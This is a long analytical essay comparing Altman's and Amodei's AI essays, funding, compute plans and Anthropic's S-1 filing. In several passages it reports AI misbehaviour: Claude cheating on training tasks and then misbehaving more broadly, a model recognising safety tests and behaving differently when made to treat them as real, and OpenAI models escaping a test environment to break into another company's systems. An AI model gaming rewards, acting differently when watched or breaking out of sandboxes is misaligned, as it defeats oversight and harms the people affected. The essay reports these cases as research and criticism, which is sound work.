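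## Are the essays forecasts, business plans or attempts to persuade?

OpenAI decides when to release what it builds, so when Altman predicts the pace of AI, he is partly predicting his own decisions. He also wants readers to welcome the result. Amodei is in the same position at Anthropic. Their essays therefore mix forecasts, business plans and attempts to persuade, which need to be judged in different ways.

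A statement is a forecast if something observed by a certain date could show it to be false. A plan describes what the company will build or do, and its managers could cancel it. Persuasion is meant to influence what readers want, fear or support, and would be pointless if they all agreed already.

A forecast fails because its author misjudged the world, but a plan may fail simply because the company changed its mind. An attempt to persuade can't turn out true or false. An author who mixes the three can call a missed date a goal afterwards, or present a goal beforehand as something that will happen anyway.

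The table applies the test to four sentences from "The Gentle Singularity" and four from "Machines of Loving Grace".

| Quotation | Author | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Altman | Forecast and plan | It names a year, though no measure of novelty, and OpenAI was building such systems |
| "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp" | Altman | Persuasion in the form of a forecast | It has no date and no price |
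| "building a brain for the world" | Altman | Plan and persuasion | It describes the industry's work and makes it sound like a gift |
| "it's critically important to widely distribute access to superintelligence" | Altman | Persuasion and plan | It tells society what to want, and OpenAI sells access |
| "Most mental illness can probably be cured" | Amodei | Forecast | It fails if most mental illness is still incurable ten years after powerful AI arrives |
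| "a dream scenario—perhaps a goal to aim for" | Amodei | Persuasion with a forecast's numbers | He attaches a growth rate of 20% a year but doesn't predict it |
| "democracies need to be able to set the terms" | Amodei | Persuasion | It asks for a policy |
| "it is a world worth fighting for" | Amodei | Persuasion | No event could show it to be false |

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the phrase "too cheap to meter" in 1954 to describe the electricity he promised people's children would have. Household electricity is still metered, and OpenAI itself meters developers' usage, charging them by the token.

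Altman mostly presents plans as forecasts. In his sequence for 2025 to 2027, agents, insights and robots all "arrive", as though nobody had to decide to build and sell them, which makes OpenAI's work sound inevitable. His near dates are also more credible than an outsider's would be, because he knows what his researchers are working on.

Amodei hardly mentions what Anthropic will build. His medical chapters are mostly forecasts, and he usually turns to persuasion where he is less confident that a good result will come about by itself. He expects market forces to deliver many of AI's benefits, but he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy, so he writes that "we are going to have to fight for that outcome".

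### Why Amodei usually avoids this kind of writing

Amodei opens his essay with four reasons why he and Anthropic seldom write about the benefits of AI. The first is that talking about risks achieves more, because people's actions can greatly change the risks, while most of the benefits are coming anyway. The second is that AI companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists" or seem to be distracting people from its downsides. He adds that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising investments you already own.

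He also dislikes how some company leaders talk about the future, as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks a science-fiction tone makes readers take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. He confirmed this purpose in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), writing that he had felt it important "to give people something inspiring to fight for". So he is open about the essay being partly persuasion. His warning about propaganda is to his credit, but it also makes the essay more persuasive, since readers tend to trust a writer who admits to having an interest. The admission doesn't make the tenfold speed-up any more or less likely.

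Amodei's essay has since become part of how Anthropic presents itself. Anthropic cites it when describing the Anthropic Institute, its centre for studying AI's effects on society, and states that AI of the kind the essay describes "is coming far sooner than many think". In the essay, Amodei had left the question of when such AI would arrive for another essay.

### What the companies were doing at the time

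Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024, while OpenAI was negotiating a funding round that closed nine days later at $6.6 billion and valued the company at $157 billion. In the essay he warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. An investor could easily read that as a reason to fund chips and energy.

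In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote in "Three Observations" that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. Anthropic was also raising money. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024, and Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in the company the next month.

These dates show that both men had an incentive to sound hopeful, but not that either was insincere. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both companies raised money so often that an essay published in almost any month would have appeared close to a deal. Large investors can question a chief executive in private and inspect the accounts, so they have little need for his essays. Potential recruits, officials and journalists rely on them much more.

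The footnote about Microsoft in "Three Observations" shows a more direct link between an essay's wording and money. Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI at the time, its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. Press reports in December 2024 said the companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. A casual remark that AGI was coming into view could therefore have looked like a move in a contract dispute.

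Altman wrote that "we do not intend to alter or interpret the definitions" in that agreement, and that he expected the partnership to last. The footnote was a sensible precaution, though he called it silly and blamed journalists looking for clicks. OpenAI was using the same word for a forecast in public and a commercial threshold in private, and an AI could meet one definition without meeting the other.

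### "Abundant Intelligence": from a forecast to a building programme

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a letter of intent to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The next day Altman published a short essay, "Abundant Intelligence".

He argues there that demand for AI will keep growing astonishingly fast. If AI also keeps improving, he says, then "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" it could find a cure for cancer, or provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. With too little computing power, people would have to choose between the two, and he says nobody wants to make that choice, "so let's go build".

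Altman's cancer example uses 10 gigawatts, the same size as the Nvidia deal. He doesn't explain why 10 gigawatts would be enough or why 5 would not, and the word "maybe" means that the claim can't be proved wrong. The choice between cancer and tutoring is also artificial, because a data centre can work on one and then the other, and cancer research has to wait for trials in patients however many chips it has. A week later OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, and Altman soon reported that people were generating far more videos than expected. Medicine and education were therefore not the only uses competing for OpenAI's computers. This doesn't prove that he cared less about cancer, since entertainment can help to pay for research.

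Altman's plan is to build "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week", which he expects to take years. He also gives the business reason, that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue".

A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year, about a ninth of the average electricity consumption of the United States. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a common industry estimate at the time, the factory's output would cost $2.6 trillion a year, roughly a twelfth of the American economy. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, compared the power needs of just the projects OpenAI had already announced with the demand of New York City and San Diego combined on a very hot day. Gardizy (2025) reported that Altman had internally suggested a total of 250 gigawatts by 2033. Reaching that total at a gigawatt a week would take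 almost five years, so the factory would have to be running at full speed by early 2029.

That month OpenAI also published a policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than eight a week. The comparison shows that a country can build on this scale. But it makes the plan look somewhat more feasible than it is, because much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce full power only part of the time, while data centres run day and night.

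In June, Altman predicted that AI would become abundant. By September he was presenting abundance as something the world needs and OpenAI as the company to supply it. OpenAI's plan doesn't follow from the forecast alone, because someone could accept that AI will be extremely useful and still expect cheaper models or other companies' data centres to meet most of the demand.

### The entente

Amodei's main political proposal is an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. He worries that AI will help dictators by making propaganda and surveillance much more effective, and concludes that democracies must be ahead when powerful AI arrives.

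In the strategy Amodei describes, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. More and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. He hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won.

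The strategy depends on his forecast. He says that even a temporary advantage would be enough, which makes sense if powerful AI is two or three years away and the side that gets it first can turn a short lead into a lasting one. If it is twenty years away, adversaries have time to develop their own chip industries, and the restrictions give them a strong reason to do so. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House likewise used a predicted date for powerful AI to support its request for tighter export controls.

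Someone who shares Amodei's fear of dictatorship could still object to his strategy. A government that expects to face a militarily superior coalition may take risks to catch up, or attack before the lead becomes decisive. Building AI quickly leaves less time to make it safe. The strategy also depends on the leading democracy using its AI well. Amodei recognises some of these problems, since he says the strategy would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" and close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments.

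That cooperation has since broken down in his own case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

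Anthropic stands to gain from chip controls. They slow down its Chinese competitors, some of which give their models away, and leave more chips for American buyers. A strategy of building quickly also favours companies that are already building. On the other hand, Anthropic lost revenue when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and its dispute with the Pentagon has been expensive. This suggests that Amodei believes in the policy, but because the policy also helps his company, his belief needs more evidence from others than it would if the policy only cost the company money.

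### What predictions do to the world

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, customers hear a false rumour that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Amodei uses the same idea against pessimists, calling the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". By the same reasoning, a hopeful prediction can also help to bring about what it predicts.

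In the 1990s Harro van Lente, who studies expectations about technology, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers say something is possible, funders and rivals come to expect it, and then everyone has to work towards it for fear of falling behind. Moore's law is the standard example. Chipmakers planned their research around a regular doubling because they assumed their competitors would keep to it, which helped make the prediction true for decades. "Abundant Intelligence" goes through the same steps in a few paragraphs, from what AI might do, to what the world needs, to what OpenAI must build.

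A self-fulfilling prediction can still be right, so the essays' effect on investment isn't simply a reason to distrust them. Confidence attracts investment, which pays for data centres and researchers, so the essays may bring forward the arrival of powerful AI. But this works only for things that money and effort can produce, and confidence can't make a tumour respond to a drug. The effect therefore supports Altman's near dates for new AI systems much more than Amodei's predictions of cures.

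Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, found a different pattern when he studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who made the measurements knew the weaknesses in them and had doubts, while the most certain people were committed to the programme but didn't do the technical work. If this applied to AI, chief executives would be more confident than their researchers. OpenAI's joint statement of November 2025 was indeed more cautious than Altman's essay of that June.

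Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, writes that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that "this is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives tone down their fears for the press. He was accusing both companies of recklessness, so he had little reason to make their leaders look honest. His account is evidence that the leaders believe what they say about the power of AI, but it has no bearing on whether they are right about medicine, where few AI researchers have special knowledge.

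### Self-interest and costly signals

Amodei owns part of Anthropic, which gives him a reason to make its prospects sound good. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he has a similar reason because he raises money for the company. Both men also compete with other companies for researchers. An essay about curing most diseases gives a biologist or programmer a reason to choose Anthropic even if a competitor pays more. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* as reporting that Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and talks every two weeks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests".

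According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), the magazine called Anthropic's public messaging a master class in "narrative capture". It also reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, had complained that Anthropic secretly circulated draft legislation to American lawmakers. Amodei replied that the company wants a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer raises standards for everyone.

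Defenders of the essays can point out that companies rarely ask governments to regulate them, and that leaders who wanted only to sell more AI would be unlikely to warn officials about it. In a 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei weighs the case for regulation but concedes that it can reduce a product's benefits and that regulators often lack the information they need. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured voluntary steps to slow AI development as well as binding rules for all companies.

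Critics answer that a warning that a product could transform or destroy the world is also a claim that it is extremely powerful. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a seller's inflated claims. Rules can also be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small competitor. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter about Anthropic's stock market flotation, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI. They disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so the letter is harder to dismiss as one faction's view. But a rule that helps Anthropic can still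 be a good rule, so the accusation doesn't settle whether governments should adopt it.

The money these companies have committed is better evidence of what they believe, because a company that expected AI to level off would be foolish to sign such large contracts. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has already secured more than the 10 gigawatts of American infrastructure it promised in January 2025 to secure by 2029, though some of that capacity may be contracted and not yet running. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate.

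Still, the spending shows only that the companies expect enormous demand for AI. Selling programming tools to businesses could justify the spending even if AI never cured a disease. The leaders are also largely risking other people's money, since much of it comes from outside investors.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in such a document without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An essay on a personal website carries much less legal risk. Comparing the filing with the essay shows how Anthropic describes the same future when mistakes could lead to expensive lawsuits.

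Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity in the long term. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the filing.

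| Subject | Amodei's essay, 2024 | Anthropic's filing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten | A bigger economic change than industrialisation, electricity and the internet, according to Reuters on the draft |
| Who benefits | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years | AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" |
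| Democracy | AI has no built-in tendency to help it, but the entente could | Authoritarian governments could use AI to create surveillance states |
| Danger to humanity | Largely set aside for the length of the essay | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Power of AI companies | It is "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world" | The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, though a separate trust can elect most of the board |

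Anthropic is as confident in the filing as Amodei was in the essay that AI will change the world enormously. The risk of being sued does little to test that claim, because American courts generally treat vague optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. The filing and the essay differ most clearly on who benefits. Amodei also worried about inequality in the essay, but he gave an estimate for the hopeful outcome, while Anthropic warns of the opposite outcome in the filing.

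Legal incentives also distort the filing. A company may have to pay for leaving out a danger but not for listing one that never materialises, so lawyers include almost everything. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But the risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400, so length is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is.

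Commentators disagree about how frank the warnings are because they use different standards. Mills calls them the wildest in the history of such filings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. The warnings are extreme for a company selling shares. But they are mild compared with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, since the filing says only that AI "could" destroy humanity and he has, as Nolan notes, put the chance at between 10% and 25%.

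Anthropic's filing also describes dangers to the public in terms of their effect on its business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that models improving too quickly for the company's safety measures "could adversely affect our business". Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, mocks a similar warning that errors building up from one model to the next threaten Anthropic's ability to release useful products. This is normal in a document written for shareholders, but it makes the filing a poor guide to what the same events would mean for everyone else.

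Amodei repeated his medical forecast to investors in the flotation video about four diseases. He gave a number of years to people who were deciding whether to buy shares, which suggests he was sincere. But his wording in the video was easier to satisfy than the essay's, because a disease can stop being a major unsolved problem while many people still have it.

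## How do the essays deal with the dangers of AI?

Anthropic's filing warns investors about dangers that Amodei deliberately left out of "Machines of Loving Grace". He says at the start that he will describe a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". But he also writes that most people underestimate both the benefits of AI and how bad the risks could be, and that the risks are all that stands between humanity and a fundamentally good future.

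Much of Amodei's argument depends on this condition. One of his five limits on intelligence is that AI shouldn't break laws or harm people to get results faster. An AI would respect that limit only if it had suitable goals, and Amodei says in a parenthesis that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He adds in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the most society can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

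The condition also lowers the chance that Amodei's predictions will come true. Suppose a reader accepts his estimate of a 10% to 25% risk of catastrophe and thinks a compressed century has an even chance of happening if there is no catastrophe (a figure chosen here for illustration). The overall chance is then about 38% to 45%. It would be lower still if the compressed century also depended on everything else going right.

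### Altman's two steps

Near the end of "The Gentle Singularity", Altman acknowledges "serious challenges" and suggests two steps to address them. The first is to solve alignment, meaning that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country.

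In "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling by appealing to their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. He also warns that even a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm across hundreds of millions of users, and that whole classes of jobs will go away.

Altman doesn't explain how to solve alignment, how anyone would know it was solved, or what OpenAI would do if superintelligence came first. The last omission is the most serious, because his plan works only if alignment is solved before superintelligence arrives, and he opens the essay by announcing that the takeoff has already started.

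Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes through the essay passage by passage. He thanks Altman for publishing it and says there is much good in it. He also defends Altman against the complaint that he mentions new policy ideas without naming any. Mowshowitz argues that politically painful trade-offs are easier to discuss once they are unavoidable, and that raising them earlier only invites attack.

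Mowshowitz doubts that people can adapt to superintelligence, and he disputes several of Altman's reassurances. Altman writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, which Mowshowitz takes as little more than a prediction that they will be alive. Altman expects people to "merge" gradually with machines, but Mowshowitz sees no reason for a merger once the human half adds nothing. He also thinks Altman treats superintelligence as one more tool, when it would be more capable than the people supposedly using it.

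Mowshowitz's harshest criticism is of Altman's two-step plan, which he calls contradictory. AI would first act on what humanity collectively wants, and then individual users would get a lot of freedom. If a user wants something that humanity as a whole does not, the AI can't satisfy both. Altman says society should set "broad bounds" and start discussing them soon, but Mowshowitz complains that Altman avoids that discussion himself. He also says the essay doesn't discuss how ordinary people would keep any power once AI did the work that gives them influence, or suggest that alignment might be hard.

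The contradiction may be resolvable, since countries already combine personal freedom with laws. But laws work because the police and courts are stronger than almost anyone who breaks them. Altman doesn't say who could enforce society's bounds on a superintelligence, or on the people who control one.

Others disagree about whether Altman's aim is right. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that developers won't be able to reliably give a superintelligence any goal, and thinks the social media example makes the problem look like a choice between short-term and long-term goals. Jeffrey Ladish replied that Altman is "wildly optimistic" but that his aim is about right.

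### Is it useful to describe success?

Mowshowitz accuses both Altman and Amodei of dismissing the important concerns, though he grants that some people need to hear how good a world with advanced AI could be. A stronger defence of such essays is that people can't judge how much risk to accept, or how long to wait, without some idea of what AI could bring. If it could cure most diseases, each year of delay would mean many avoidable deaths, which a government considering a slowdown should take into account. If the benefits would be modest, there is little reason to accept a serious risk. A careful estimate of the benefits is therefore useful even to someone who expects things to go badly.

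This defence suits Amodei better than Altman. Amodei states his condition and works out what would follow from it. Altman predicts that living through the change will "probably" feel manageable. That is a claim about whether things will go right, so he needs to argue for it.

A condition also helps only if readers remember it. TechRadar reported that Altman had revealed AGI to be "now inevitable", although his essay often used words like "may" and "likely". According to a September 2026 headline about Amodei, AI could cure most major diseases within the next decade. The headline omitted his two conditions, that powerful AI must exist first and that everything must go right.

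Two news items don't show how most people read the essays, and some readers were more careful. The newsletter Faster, Please welcomes rapid growth, but its article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* warned that Altman meant to persuade as well as inform, starting with his title. Altman and Amodei both made it easy to forget that success was conditional, because they described success at length and failure in a few lines. The independent scenario "AI 2027", by contrast, has a second ending in which AI destroys humanity. Amodei described what could go wrong in a separate essay 15 months later.

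### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei published this second essay on 26 January 2026. It is about 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The title comes from a scene in the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI and his view that it may arrive soon. He wants people to admit uncertainty and to discuss the risks without "doomerism", his term for thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. He also wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

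Amodei then imagines that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. All of them are much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as anyone else. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and thinks a competent one might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century, or ever.

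By a rough calculation, a new country of 50 million people thinking ten times as fast as normal would do 500 million years' worth of human thinking every year. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, so the country would do more than 50 times as much intellectual work as all of them together, and its work would be better.

Amodei divides the adviser's worries into five classes.

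| Risk | What could happen | Amodei's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI acts on goals of its own and overpowers humanity | Train AI to have a stable, good character; study its inner workings; monitor it and publish any problems; pass laws that require openness |
| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist or a disturbed individual uses AI to make a biological weapon | Block dangerous answers; screen orders for DNA; develop faster vaccines and better protective equipment |
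| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for surveillance, propaganda or autonomous weapons | Sell no chips or chipmaking tools to China's rulers; give democracies AI for defence but ban its worst uses at home; watch AI companies closely |
| Economic disruption | Many people lose their jobs, and a few become extremely rich | Collect better data on jobs; encourage companies to do more rather than cut staff; give more to charity; tax the rich more |
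| Indirect effects | Very fast progress destabilises society or leaves people without a purpose | Use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent the problems |

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, although he is much more worried about it than Amodei is. His main objection to Amodei's thought experiment about a country of 50 million geniuses is that the country would immediately start building better AI. He thinks it makes little sense to ask what the geniuses would do over several years, because they would soon have far more capable successors. Amodei does warn that AI may soon build its next generation by itself, but his five questions are about a country whose AI stays at its initial level.

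### Why AI might turn on people

Amodei rejects two opposite views about AI autonomy. The first is that AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted, because its makers train it to follow instructions. He counters this with Anthropic's experiments. In one, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then misbehaved in other ways too, as if it had decided it was a "bad person". The researchers stopped the other misbehavior by telling Claude that cheating on those tasks was allowed and would help them.

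Amodei rejects the opposite view, that sufficiently capable AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks its proponents mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof and wrongly assume that AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He expects stranger and less predictable failures. For example, an AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral principle to the point of killing people.

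Mowshowitz calls this a caricature of the argument and quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development. Yudkowsky says the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI that wants both paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. He is right that having several goals is no protection. But Amodei also doubts that AI will pursue any goal so ruthlessly, and Yudkowsky's point about the number of goals doesn't settle whether it will.

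Which remedies could work depends on which explanation is right. If the danger comes from accidents of training, Anthropic can look for them and fix them one at a time, as it did with the cheating. If it comes from the usefulness of power, fixes that work on existing models may fail on more capable ones. Testing may not show which is true. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings to make it treat a test as a real situation.

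### Biological weapons

Amodei thinks governments and companies that use AI to seize power are probably a bigger worry than individuals who use it to cause destruction. Of the destructive uses, he worries most about biology. Few people have the skill to make a biological weapon, and those who do usually have careers and a lot to lose. AI could give that skill to people who have the motive but not the training. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the DNA sequence of the 1918 flu.

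Anthropic runs a separate filter program that blocks dangerous answers, adding nearly 5% to the cost of running some models. Amodei fears that competitors will save money by not using one, so he thinks laws may be necessary. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can run it on their own computers without the filter.

### Half of all entry-level office jobs

In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeated the figure in the new essay, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed it first among his warnings. But in the passage Axios quotes, he writes that AI "will disrupt" these jobs, which could happen without eliminating them. He also kept the one-to-five-year span, which now ends in January 2031 instead of 2030.

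Amodei acknowledges that earlier machines didn't cause lasting unemployment. When they did 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and when they did nearly all of it, people moved to factories and offices. He expects AI to be different because it is improving faster than people can retrain and can do much of the mental work they might move to. He adds that new versions quickly fix the weaknesses that would have left people something to do.

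Amodei is also less confident in his argument from "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that the benefits of trade would protect human jobs for a while. Economists say people can benefit from trading with someone who is better at everything, as long as they specialise in what they are least bad at. In the new essay, he writes that this logic breaks down if AI is thousands of times more productive, because even tiny costs of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit. Suppose using AI for a clerk's daily work costs ten cents, including whatever else the same computers could have earned. If instructing the clerk and checking the results costs more than that, an employer has no reason to accept the clerk's help even for free.

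Amodei worries about concentrated wealth as well as work. When he wrote, Elon Musk's fortune of about $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2% of the American economy, or roughly $600 billion today. Amodei tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But he describes all these economic measures as ways to buy time, because he expects that AI will eventually be able to do everything.

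Kahn thought the remedies in Amodei's essay were more worth reading than the warnings. Mowshowitz liked many of the warnings but thought the remedies were far too weak for the dangers the essay describes.

### A warning from inside the race

Amodei warns that commercial competition will make AI harder to control, though he runs one of the competing companies. He defends this by arguing that nobody can stop AI or slow it down much. If one company stopped, he says, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and dictatorships would carry on even if every democracy stopped. He sees a path only to "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny China the chips it needs and use the few years gained to build AI more carefully under common rules.

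Mowshowitz agrees about the chips, but he titles his discussion of this passage "Oh Well Back To Racing". He objects that Amodei doesn't even propose building the capacity to slow down later if necessary.

Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should assume the situation might be very dangerous until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The first statement is about how Anthropic itself should act, while the second is mainly about what governments should impose on everyone. But Stewart has noticed a real change of emphasis, and waiting for evidence is risky if the signs of danger may be sudden and hard to spot, as Anthropic also warned in 2023.

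Amodei may be right that no company can achieve much by stopping alone. But every leading company can make the same argument, so all of them may keep racing even if all would prefer to slow down together. He recognises this problem when he discusses filters against biological weapons, and asks for laws to solve it. He says nobody could enforce an agreement with dictatorships on the race as a whole.

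Amodei calls chips and the tools to make them the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. If controlling chips can hold China back for years, counting them might help governments check that everyone is keeping to an agreement. This would be harder than an export ban, because inspectors need the other side's cooperation, and better algorithms would let cheaters get by with fewer chips. Amodei's conclusion could still be right, but he reaches it in a few sentences, and it allows Anthropic to continue.

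### Altman on the singularity in 2026

Altman first became bolder about the singularity, then more cautious. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, wrote that Altman seemed to be rebuking critics who worry about the harm AI could do to society.

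Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech told Quiroz-Gutierrez that what happened at OpenAI didn't show that the singularity had arrived. For that, he said, AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, also rejected Altman's claim.

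Jackson's reply is convincing about the singularity but not very reassuring about safety, because an AI without goals of its own can still do damage by pursuing an assigned task in ways that nobody approved. The argument over the word "singularity" is also hard to settle, since people use it differently. Zahn defines it as the point at which AI can improve itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, expected people and computers to merge around 2045. Altman describes a gradual change, so he can count almost any new ability as a sign that it is under way.

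Sam Altman has gone from saying that the singularity had begun to saying that it was still ahead. In June 2025 he wrote that the world was past the event horizon, and in July 2026 he said it was in the singularity. But on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

He was also much more worried than in his essay. He said he wasn't very confident that AI could start fully improving itself without something going wrong for people, and that "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it may go. Sanders understood him to want governments to limit how intelligent AI gets relative to people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, emphasised limits that the AI companies would agree among themselves.

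Altman said such limits seemed more important than letting everyone use new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" had made wide access half of its plan and had not mentioned limits on the pace of research. He was now asking for more restraint than Amodei had thought possible in January. It is unclear how he would reconcile such limits with OpenAI's plans. The 2025 essay called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, and a strict limit on intelligence relative to people could rule out superintelligence altogether. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, was only 15 months away.

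## How does their method differ from that of independent scenarios?

*AI 2027* is mainly about AI improving itself faster than people can follow, something Altman now wants to limit. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published the scenario in April 2025, two months before "The Gentle Singularity". The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called Amodei's essay a manifesto and the scenario "rigorously researched" science fiction.

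In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland summarises the plot. By early 2026, AI has made software progress 1.5 times as fast at OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company. In early 2027, AI comes close to doing all the company's coding, and China steals the model. AI then speeds up its own improvement until, by the end of the year, it is far better than the best humans at every mental task.

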